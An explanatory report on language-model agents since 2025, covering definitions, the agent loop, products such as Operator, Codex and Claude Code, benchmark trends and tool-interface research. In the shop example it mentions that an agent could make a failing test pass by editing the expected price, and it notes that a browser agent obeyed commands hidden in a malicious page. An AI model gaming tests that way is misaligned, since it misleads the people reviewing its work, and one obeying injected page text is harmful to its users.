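# AI agents since 2025: what they can do, and how far they can improve without new base models

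## What makes an AI system an agent

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a program or opening a web page, and returns the results to the model, which then produces its next output. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches a limit. Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s, but agents built on language models became a large commercial category only recently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than twice as many research papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

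Agents attract interest partly because developers can improve them without training a new large model. Training one from scratch costs so much that only a few companies can do it. Changing the software around an existing model is cheap, and so, by comparison, is a modest amount of further training. How much these cheaper methods can improve agents is a separate question from how good the next large model will be.

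### Models, tokens and training

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and companies usually charge for a model's use by the token. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so the answer grows one token at a time. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account at one time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, points out that the window has to hold the output as well as the input. Information outside the window can affect the answer only if training has already built it into the weights.

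A base model is the network produced by the first and largest training run, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and other data. It tends to continue a text rather than respond to it. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, makes the model follow instructions reliably. Post-training includes fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely.

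### The agent loop

The software around the model is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. It supplies the instructions, tools and memory, and it controls the loop. In Bolin's description the loop runs as follows:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt, the text that it will send to the model. The prompt contains the user's request, standing instructions from the developer and a description of each available tool.
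2. The model produces output. This is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular command, search or other action.
3. If the output is a tool call, the scaffold runs it. The model itself executes nothing.
4. The scaffold adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Control then returns to the user.

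The growing prompt is the model's only record of what has happened so far. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, which can fill the context window. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the task is complete. Developers often add a second stopping rule, such as a maximum number of cycles, according to *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

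A small example shows what the loop adds. Suppose an online shop gives 10% off orders of 100 dollars or more. A software test checks that an order of exactly 100 dollars comes to 90, but it fails, and a programmer tells an agent to fix the problem. The model first outputs a tool call to run the test, and the scaffold returns the result: expected 90, got 100. The model then requests the file with the discount rule, which applies only to orders over 100 dollars. Its third output is an edit that changes "more than" to "at least", and its fourth is a request to run all the tests.

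The discount test now passes, but another fails. The shop also sends a gift card with orders over 100 dollars, and both offers used the same line of code. This failure goes into the context like any other result. The model's next outputs undo the first edit, give the discount its own rule and run the tests again. All of them pass, and the model writes a closing message describing the change.

The programmer could instead give the same request to a chat assistant, a product that answers a message and then waits for the next one, by pasting in the test and the discount rule. The assistant may well suggest the same first edit, since it could be using the same model. But the programmer then has to do the scaffold's job of putting the edit into the file, running the tests, noticing the broken gift-card rule and coming back with the new error.

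The example also suggests why programming was an early success for agents. Anthropic stresses in its guide that an agent needs "ground truth" from its surroundings at each step, and automated tests provide some of it. But an agent could also have made the first test pass by changing the expected price from 90 to 100, and the loop would have ended in the same way. Anthropic therefore still recommends that a human review whether a solution fits the wider requirements of the system.

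### Definitions that turn on who controls the steps

Not everyone uses "agent" to mean this loop. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find that the term still has no standard definition, and they compare the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by how they work, with the language model directing its own process and tool use.

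Anthropic contrasts agents with workflows, in which a developer sets the sequence of steps in advance. A program that asks a model to write an advertisement and then translate it is a workflow, and it would still be one if it had fifty steps. The shop could also have used a workflow that runs the test, sends the error and the file to a model, applies the edit, runs the test again and stops. This would have been cheaper and more predictable, but it would have left the gift-card rule broken unless the developer had foreseen that kind of failure. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted.

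The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats an agent as a model plus a harness, and excludes single calls to a model, fixed retrieval systems and scripts that do not change course as new observations arrive. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who had gathered 211 definitions from readers, settles on a shorter one: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He explains that the goal implies a stopping condition and need not come from a person, because one model can set a task for another.

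These definitions are easy to apply, which is probably why engineers like them. But they are broad enough to include both a model that can call a calculator in a loop and one that can spend a company's money for a week without supervision. Anyone worried about the second system needs a way to distinguish it from the first.

### Definitions that turn on degree

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to sort systems into agents and non-agents. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

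- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, or how far it affects the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if designed to achieve a measurable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and writes the summary, while a more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. The four characteristics also exclude some machines that run by themselves. A factory robot may work for days without an operator, but its actions affect only the product in front of it, and they consider it autonomous but without agency.

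Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn a similar idea into scores. They compare seven earlier definitions and extract four properties, each with a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so that moderate power over physical objects scores higher than moderate power inside a simulation. Goal complexity rises as a system can split a goal into more subgoals and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They score four systems:

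| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scheme covers much more than the loop definition. It gives profiles to AlphaGo and the car, which are not language models, and to ChatGPT-3.5, which used no tools. The scores are two researchers' judgements, not measurements. The third row also differs from the second in two ways, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a stronger model and had tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the profile of a single underlying model can vary hugely with the tools and environment a developer gives it, which is their most important point for improving an existing model.

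*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents on autonomy alone, according to the user's role. Its running example is a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the research while the agent suggests search terms. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, and the two divide the work. At level 3 the user is a consultant, and the agent leads but asks for preferences and expert advice. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it needs something like a password or permission for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

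Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has a low level if it must ask before every action, and a calculator that runs unattended in the background can have a high one. This seems right about products, but their proposed test fits this view less well. In the test, an agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing human help until it passes some threshold, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. A more capable model would need less help, so the test would measure capability along with design. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nonetheless adopts the levels to sort the agents that organisations build for internal use, with stricter controls at higher levels.

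Staufer and colleagues combined all three of these schemes into a yes-or-no test for their index of deployed agents. To qualify, a product must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, reach at least level 2 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, and adapt to new tasks. It must also be publicly available and of general use. Of 95 candidates, 30 qualified. The agent that repaired the shop's discount would easily meet the first two conditions, but it would not qualify if it could only edit code. Nearly all of the 30 rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so much of what distinguishes one agent from another must lie outside the base model.

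### Why "agent" became a loose word in 2025

While researchers were refining these scales, companies were using the word "agent" more loosely. By March 2025 they were applying it to autonomous systems, fixed workflows and products they had previously sold as assistants, according to Fortune's *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025). Customers could not easily tell what a product did or compare its test results with a rival's. In June the research firm Gartner called the relabelling of chatbots and assistants "agent washing". It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents offered real ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025). That number depends on how Gartner defined an agent, and a definition that required only "tools in a loop" might well have produced a higher one.

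Companies had an obvious commercial motive to stretch the term "agent", and the definitions made this easy. A definition based on working "independently" describes a benefit to the customer but not the mechanism, so almost any automated product can be said to meet it. Willison regards OpenAI as the largest source of the confusion. In March 2025 the company released a developer kit for agents that came close to the loop definition. In July it gave the name "ChatGPT agent" to a feature that operates a web browser. In October Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI's press material still defined an agent as a system that works independently for the user.

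The ordinary meaning of "agent" added to the confusion. Businesses already employed customer-support and sales agents, so some buyers thought an AI agent was a replacement for one. Willison objects to this usage because software, unlike an employee, cannot take responsibility for a mistake.

People who build these systems now use the word "agent" more consistently. Willison judged in September 2025 that engineers mostly meant a system that runs tools in a loop, and a 2026 survey by Guo and colleagues is consistent with that. Lassiter and Bent's findings suggest that outside engineering, it is still worth asking what a speaker means by the word.

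### What "without new base models" means

The claim that agents can improve "without new base models" is open to a similar looseness, because some ways of improving an agent leave the network alone and others alter it. In both the strict and the wider sense, the base model stays fixed. Nobody repeats the first large training run with a new network, more data or more computing power. The strict sense also freezes the weights of the finished model, post-training included, so that every change lies in the scaffold or in how often the scaffold calls the model. The wider sense allows further post-training of the same base model. The shop's agent gives an example of each kind of change:

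| What changes | Example | Strict sense | Wider sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command that finds every use of a rule in the code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Prompts | An instruction never to edit the tests | Allowed | Allowed |
| Memory | A file of notes from earlier repairs | Allowed | Allowed |
| Number of attempts | Ten separate repairs, of which the scaffold keeps one that passes | Allowed | Allowed |
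| Cooperation between copies | One copy of the model writes the repair and another reviews it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Post-training | Reinforcement learning on thousands of failing tests | Excluded | Allowed |
| Base model | A larger network, trained from scratch | Excluded | Excluded |

The wider sense is close to what *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls "post-training enhancements". The term covers anything developers do to a model after its initial training, including changes that involve no further training. The paper sorts these techniques into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning.

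These categories do not match the strict and wider senses. A developer can give a model a new tool by describing it in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. But two of the tool-using systems that Davidson and colleagues review, Toolformer and WebGPT, needed fine-tuning, which used roughly 0.1% and 0.01% of the computation of the original training run. Showing a model a few solved examples, or asking it to reason step by step, required no fine-tuning. Most of the fine-tuning in their review used less than 1% of the original run's computation, though one project that trained a model further on carefully cleaned scientific text used about 10%. These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to how much computation developers use for post-training now. They do show that the boundary between improving a base model and making a new one is partly a convention,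 because it would be odd to keep calling the result the same base model if further training grew as large as the first run.

A scaffold may generate a hundred solutions and use a second model, trained for the purpose, to pick the best. The model that writes the solutions has not changed, but the system contains newly trained weights, so this is a change only in the wider sense. The same is true of fine-tuning a small model on explanations from a larger one, but if the larger model is itself new, part of the gain comes from a new base model. Letting a model produce more reasoning tokens before it acts is a change in the strict sense, although the model may have learned to use those tokens well in earlier post-training.

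The distinction matters in practice because anyone who can send text to a model can try the strict changes, whereas post-training requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service from the company that holds them. Outsiders may also find it hard to identify the source of an improvement in a new release, since companies often change the scaffold and the post-training together and seldom say which of their models share a base. The same technique can also be used in either category. Guo and colleagues describe planning, checking and recovery from errors as behaviours that developers first wrote into scaffolds and increasingly train into the weights. For example, a scaffold that forces the shop's agent to rerun every test after each edit is a strict improvement, while training the model to do so unprompted is a wider one, though the programmer watching the agent might see no difference.

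## The agent products of 2025 and what they could do

The agents that companies launched in 2025 all ran much the same loop and differed mainly in what their tool calls acted on. Browser and computer agents clicked and typed on a screen, research agents read the web and wrote reports, and coding agents edited and ran software. General agents combined several of these abilities. OpenAI made each of its first three agents by taking a model from its GPT-4o or o3 line and training it further, with reinforcement learning, on one kind of work. That would count as improvement without a new base model in the wider sense but not in the strict one.

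### Browser and computer agents

Anthropic put a feature called computer use into public beta on 22 October 2024. It lets a Claude model operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI released Operator, a similar agent for web browsers, on 23 January 2025, at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States.

A user described a task to Operator, such as ordering groceries or booking a campsite, and Operator carried it out in a remote browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a version of the agent loop in which the model receives screenshots and its tool calls are clicks, scrolls and typing. Because the model works from screenshots, a website does not need a special interface for programs.

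OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes when the user had to step in. Operator asked the user to take over to enter passwords and payment details and to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. It asked for confirmation before submitting an order or sending an email. The user had to watch it work on email and financial sites, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transactions. Operator usually produced a completed action, such as an order, rather than a document.

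OpenAI also published small trials of Operator, with ten attempts at each task. Operator succeeded every time at making a Spotify playlist and at entering a shopping list in a to-do app. It found a suitable townhouse in Seattle only three times, and it correctly formatted a short text in an unfamiliar web editor four times. It succeeded at finding a concert hall in London three times with one prompt and eight times with another that gave exact hours and mentioned the site's search filters. Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate, but the wording of the prompt, which is very easy to change, seems to have mattered a lot.

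Some companies built the agent into a general-purpose browser. The best-known examples are Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet had no approval step like Operator's and that users could not easily redirect it once it had started. This is risky because the agent reads pages written by strangers. In 2025 security researchers showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious page as commands, an attack known as prompt injection.

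### Research agents

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025, and Google and Perplexity sold similar products. Developers advertised 12 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index for research, more than for any other use.

The user gives deep research a question and any relevant files or spreadsheets. The agent then searches the web, reads what it finds, changes its approach when a search finds nothing useful, and can run short programs to analyse data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), this takes between 5 and 30 minutes and produces a report with citations and a summary of the steps taken. At launch, the user could leave and wait for a notification. In February 2026, OpenAI added a way to interrupt the agent with new instructions or sources.

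Deep research could not log in to websites or buy anything, so it had less need than Operator to ask permission. OpenAI warned that it sometimes made up facts, had trouble telling reliable sources from rumours and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Users may find such errors in a report harder to notice than a failed booking, because checking a long report can mean redoing much of the research.

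In OpenAI's internal tests on expert-level questions, the success rate rose when the model was allowed more tool calls. Operator's model also did better when it could take more steps. Both are improvements in the strict sense, since only the limit changed. In the tests on expert-level questions, a task's estimated economic value was a better guide to success than the number of hours a human would need, so tasks that take a person a long time are not necessarily hard for a model.

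### Coding agents

Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited preview on 24 February 2025, and OpenAI launched Codex on 16 May. Competing products included Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules.

Codex works on a copy of the programmer's project, on an isolated computer in the cloud. The programmer writes a request and can also leave a file of standing instructions in the project, such as which tests to run. Codex then reads and edits files, runs commands and tests the result, usually for 1 to 30 minutes. At launch it had no internet access, and the programmer could not redirect it midway. The programmer therefore had nothing to approve until Codex returned its proposed changes, with records of the commands and test results. The programmer could then accept the changes, ask for revisions or discard them. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) still calls it essential for a person to review all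 the code before using it.

Claude Code runs in the programmer's terminal, the window for typing commands. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic promised to keep the programmer "in the loop at every step". Anthropic also reported that in early testing Claude Code finished some tasks in one pass that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. OpenAI's engineers mostly gave Codex repetitive and clearly defined jobs, such as renaming things, reorganising code and writing tests.

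### General agents

OpenAI noticed that many requests to Operator were better suited to deep research. Operator could not write a detailed report, and deep research could not click through a website or use pages that required a login. On 17 July 2025 the company combined them in ChatGPT agent, which had a visual browser, a faster text-only browser, a terminal and connections to apps such as Gmail.

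A user could ask ChatGPT agent to analyse three competitors and make a slide deck, and get back an editable file, though OpenAI admitted that the slides sometimes looked rudimentary. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the agent kept most of Operator's rules. It asked before making a purchase, needed supervision when sending email and refused bank transfers. The user could also interrupt it, take over the browser, or stop it and keep the partial results.

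At launch, ChatGPT agent scored 35.3% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing realistic spreadsheets. Its score rose to 45.5% when OpenAI let it edit the spreadsheet files directly, which shows how much a single tool can matter. People scored 71.3%.

The start-up Manus also sold a general agent, which Staufer and colleagues place in the same category as ChatGPT agent. They point out that in such products the same text box can lead to a simple answer or to a series of actions on real websites, and users may not foresee which.

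### How the launch scores have aged

Companies chose which tests to report at launch, and OpenAI published two of the main tests, BrowseComp and SWE-bench Verified. Most of the 2026 scores below come from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from the companies' own documents.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Score at launch in 2025 | Score in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Complete tasks on a full desktop computer | 38.1% (Operator's model, January) | 85.4% on a revised version (Claude Mythos Preview) |
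| BrowseComp | Find obscure information on the web | 68.9% (ChatGPT agent, July) | 88.0%, or 93.3% with several agents (Claude Mythos 5) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real problems reported in software projects | 70.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February) | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5) |

In January 2025, Operator scored far below people, who score 72.4% on OSWorld. Models have since passed that figure, but the comparison is rough because the human score comes from the original test and the newer model scores come from OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 72.6% on the test's successor, OSWorld 2.0, with credit for partly finished tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

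Operator's lead was much smaller on tests that involved only a browser. On WebArena, which uses imitation shops and forums, it scored 58.1%, compared with 57.1% for an earlier agent built specially for browsing and 78.2% for people. On WebVoyager, which uses live websites and mostly simple tasks, it only equalled the previous best of 87%. Unlike the specialized browsing agents, however, Operator's model could also operate the rest of a computer.

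OpenAI originally reported deep research's score on GAIA, a set of practical questions that require browsing and other tools. The agent scored 67.4% in a single attempt, against a previous best of 63.6%. OpenAI found that the answers had leaked widely online and had to block several websites during the test. Its results for GPT-6 Astra leave out GAIA but include BrowseComp, on which deep research had scored about 51.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, and two other models in the same comparison were within about a point, so BrowseComp no longer distinguishes the best models very well.

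SWE-bench Verified has worse problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable subset of an older test, with tasks that people had checked. Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* used the 70.3% score to advertise Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But OpenAI abandoned the test in February 2026 because of contamination, as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Test material had entered the models' training data, so a model may score well partly by remembering the answers.

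OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its own audit later estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. If the estimate is right, the model must have passed some of the broken tasks, which makes its score hard to interpret. OpenAI's newer results use other coding tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which GPT-6 Astra scored only 57.9%.

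Even with these faults, the rise on all three tests would be hard to explain without a large real improvement. The jobs that companies describe have also grown. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. But the scores from 2025 and 2026 belong to different models, often in different scaffolds, so we can't tell from them how much of the progress was possible without new base models.

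### What developers documented about autonomy and safety

Launch announcements come mostly from the largest companies. The AI Agent Index covers a broader group, and Staufer and colleagues found published capability scores for only 9 of its 30 agents. They also rated each agent on the five-level scale described earlier, which runs from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes.

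The main chat products usually operated at levels 1 to 3, because they carried out one set of actions, then waited for the next message. Browser agents operated at levels 4 and 5. The largest group was the 13 agents that businesses set up inside their own software for work such as sales and support. An employee designed such an agent step by step, at level 1 or 2. Once deployed, it could start on its own whenever an email arrived or a database changed, and it often worked at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, asked for approval by default, but users could let it run in the background without approval.

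Developers also required user approval at different points. Coding agents that run in a terminal asked before editing files or running commands, whereas browser agents tended to ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, even though they could act without supervision.

Much less information was available on safety. The Index has eight fields on safety and social impact for each of its 30 agents, and 135 of those 240 entries are empty. Only four products had a published safety assessment of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. There was no public information about testing by outsiders for 23 of the agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and Manus had information in only one.

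Some developers may have done tests that they never published, and these would not appear in the Index. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four responded with substantive comments. The lack of published tests matters because an assessment of the model alone would miss many of the risks, since the same model is more dangerous when it has access to a user's email.

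### How long agents ran and how often people stepped in

People don't always give an agent all the autonomy that the product allows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this using data from Claude Code and from other companies' agents that use Claude models. It measured the length of a turn, which is the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

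The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to users switching from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work.

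Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. Claude itself identified these reasons by reading the sessions, and Anthropic notes that Claude may not have been stopping at the right moments.

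Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main argument is that the longest turns lengthened steadily and did not jump when a new model came out. If so, people could get more from an agent without any change to the model, just by learning when to trust it. But turn length is an imperfect measure, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a more capable model may finish the same job sooner.

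Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company also released new models in those months, so these figures are weak evidence of what a fixed model could have done.

### Why coding agents spread fastest

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Almost half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Counting tool calls probably exaggerates coding's share, since one programming job can involve many file edits, but the lead is very large. In a later analysis, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled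 since late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

A major reason is that an agent can check its changes by running tests, as in the example of the shop's discount. Developers can also use these tests in training, and OpenAI trained the model behind Codex to keep running tests until they passed. Most research reports have no equivalent, because a program can't easily check whether a summary of the evidence is fair, or whether a townhouse in Seattle would suit the person who asked for it.

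Programmers can also undo mistakes easily. They already kept a history of every version of their code and reviewed one another's changes before accepting them, so an agent's work could go through the same process. If Codex produces something useless, the programmer can delete it and lose only a few minutes. Operator had to ask before sending an email because nobody can take one back. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, perhaps partly because so much of the work was coding.

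Code is also text, which is what language models read and write. A coding agent can open a file and change one line exactly, while a browser agent has to find a button in a screenshot, click it and take another screenshot to see whether anything happened. The advantage of working in text may be shrinking, given how much OSWorld scores have improved, but it was considerable in 2025.

Finally, the people who built agents were programmers. They could try each version on their own work, they knew what a good result looked like, and they did not have to persuade another profession to change its habits.

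## Tools and the interface through which a model uses them

Adding or redesigning tools is one of the simplest ways to improve an agent without changing the model's weights. But models differ greatly in how well they use tools, and that skill comes largely from training.

### How a tool call works

Suppose the online shop with the faulty discount also wants an agent to answer customers' questions about their orders. A developer first writes a definition of a tool for looking up orders, with a name, a description in plain English and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts (here, only an order number). The scaffold sends this definition to the model together with the customer's message. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, definitions take up room in the context window, and the company bills for them as input tokens.

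If the customer asks about order 4127, the model outputs short structured text with the tool's name and the number 4127. The scaffold recognises the format, runs an ordinary database query and adds the result to the context, with an identifier that links it to the call. The agent loop then continues. Results are usually text but can be images, such as the screenshots a browser agent works from.

As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model has no access to the code behind a tool. It sees only the definition and the results, so the wording of the definition matters. An older guide, Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)*, gives a good and a bad definition of a tool for looking up share prices. The bad one describes the tool in one short sentence, while the good one explains when to use it, what it returns and what a ticker symbol is.

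OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the tool correctly from its definition alone. It also advises developers not to make the model fill in any value the software already has. For example, if a customer has an order open on a shop's website, the scaffold can supply the order number. OpenAI's "strict mode" ensures that a call fits the schema, but the call can still contain the wrong order number.

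### What tools add to the same weights

A calculator gives exact answers to sums that a model would otherwise have to predict token by token. A search engine supplies facts that are too recent or too obscure to be in the weights. Running a program shows whether it works, as the failing gift-card test did for the shop's agent. Some actions are impossible without a tool, such as sending an email the model has written.

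In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) measured part of this gain by testing one model with its tools switched on and off. They fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine and two other tools. They also tested GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, without tools.

| Test | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3 |
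|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (arithmetic problems) | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | 5.9% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 46.7% | 48.8% | 65.9% |

Toolformer's calculator and calendar more than made up for its smaller size, but its search engine did not. The search engine often returned poor matches, and Toolformer could not try a better search because it could make only one call per question. It also could not pass the result of one tool to another. An agent loop lets a model make repeated calls and use earlier results in later ones.

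Toolformer's training data came mostly from the model itself. GPT-J inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and software ran them and kept those that made the next words easier to predict. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a calculator call just before "29%" helps the model predict that number. Schick and colleagues kept a call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ. L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following text when it has the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with the call but no result. τ is a threshold they chose for each tool.

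With the tools off, the fine-tuned model scored 14.8% on ASDiv, up from 7.5% for the original GPT-J, so only part of the gain came from the calculator. When Schick and colleagues repeated the experiment on smaller models, those with fewer than about 775 million weights mostly did no better with tools than without them.

### From ReAct to the Model Context Protocol

An earlier method, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), needed no training. It gave Google's PaLM-540B a few worked examples in its prompt, each alternating between thoughts, actions and observations, much like the agent loop today. The model could search Wikipedia, look for a phrase on a page or finish with an answer.

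ReAct scored 60.9% on Fever, a test of checking factual claims, compared with 56.3% when the model reasoned step by step without tools. But on HotpotQA, which has questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored 27.4%, compared with 29.4% without tools. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of wrong answers on HotpotQA by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. However, 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that found nothing useful, and 47% were reasoning errors, which included repeating the same step. The best scores on both tests came from combining ReAct with a vote among several answers produced without tools.

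*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct prompting worked because it alternated thoughts and actions. On planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a house, success depended mainly on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and small changes such as synonyms could reduce it. This is a serious objection to the original explanation but a weaker one to the loop, which agents now run without such examples. OpenAI warns that adding examples may make its reasoning models perform worse.

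A ReAct scaffold had to pick the action out of the model's ordinary text. Function calling, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, replaced this with a fixed format that developers train models to produce. Anthropic publishes standard tool definitions for common operations, such as editing files, running commands and controlling a desktop, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with these tools. It reports that Claude therefore uses them more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Anyone who switches from a custom tool to a standard one changes only the scaffold, but part of the benefit comes from earlier post-training.

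With function calling alone, developers still had to connect every service to every agent separately. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for these connections. The shop could run an MCP server that publishes definitions of its tools. Any scaffold that supports the protocol can fetch the definitions, put them in the model's context and send the model's calls to the server. MCP makes more tools available but doesn't by itself help a model use them well.

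A model can also act by writing programs. To find the late deliveries among fifty orders, an agent using ordinary tool calls might look up each order separately, while a short program can check all fifty in a loop and return only the late ones. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) tested this idea under the name CodeAct, with actions written in Python. Compared with calls in text or in JSON, a common data format, CodeAct raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points and needed up to 30% fewer actions. For most models, it did about as well as the alternatives or better.

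### SWE-agent's commands for a model

Two interfaces can allow the same actions and still produce very different results. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. The model solved 11.0% of them with a shell, the standard command line that programmers use, and 18.0% with a set of commands designed for a language model. The average cost of a solved problem rose only from $1.46 to $1.67.

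The new commands made common actions shorter and their results clearer, though the shell already allowed everything they did. A search returned a brief list of matches, and if there were more than 50, the scaffold prompted the model to be more specific. A file viewer showed 100 numbered lines at a time. An editing command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. If a syntax check found that the edit would break the code, the scaffold discarded it and prompted the model to try again.

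Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time:

| Change to the interface | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Editing command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full text of all earlier results stays in the context | 15.0% |
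| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

The editing command mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use a search-and-replace program that is awkward for multi-line changes, and neither method showed what had changed. The syntax check helped because one mistake tended to lead to more. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

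More surprisingly, the model did worse with a poor search tool than with none. When the tool showed matches one at a time, as text editors do for people, the model went through every match until it ran out of money or context, whereas a person would have skipped most of them.

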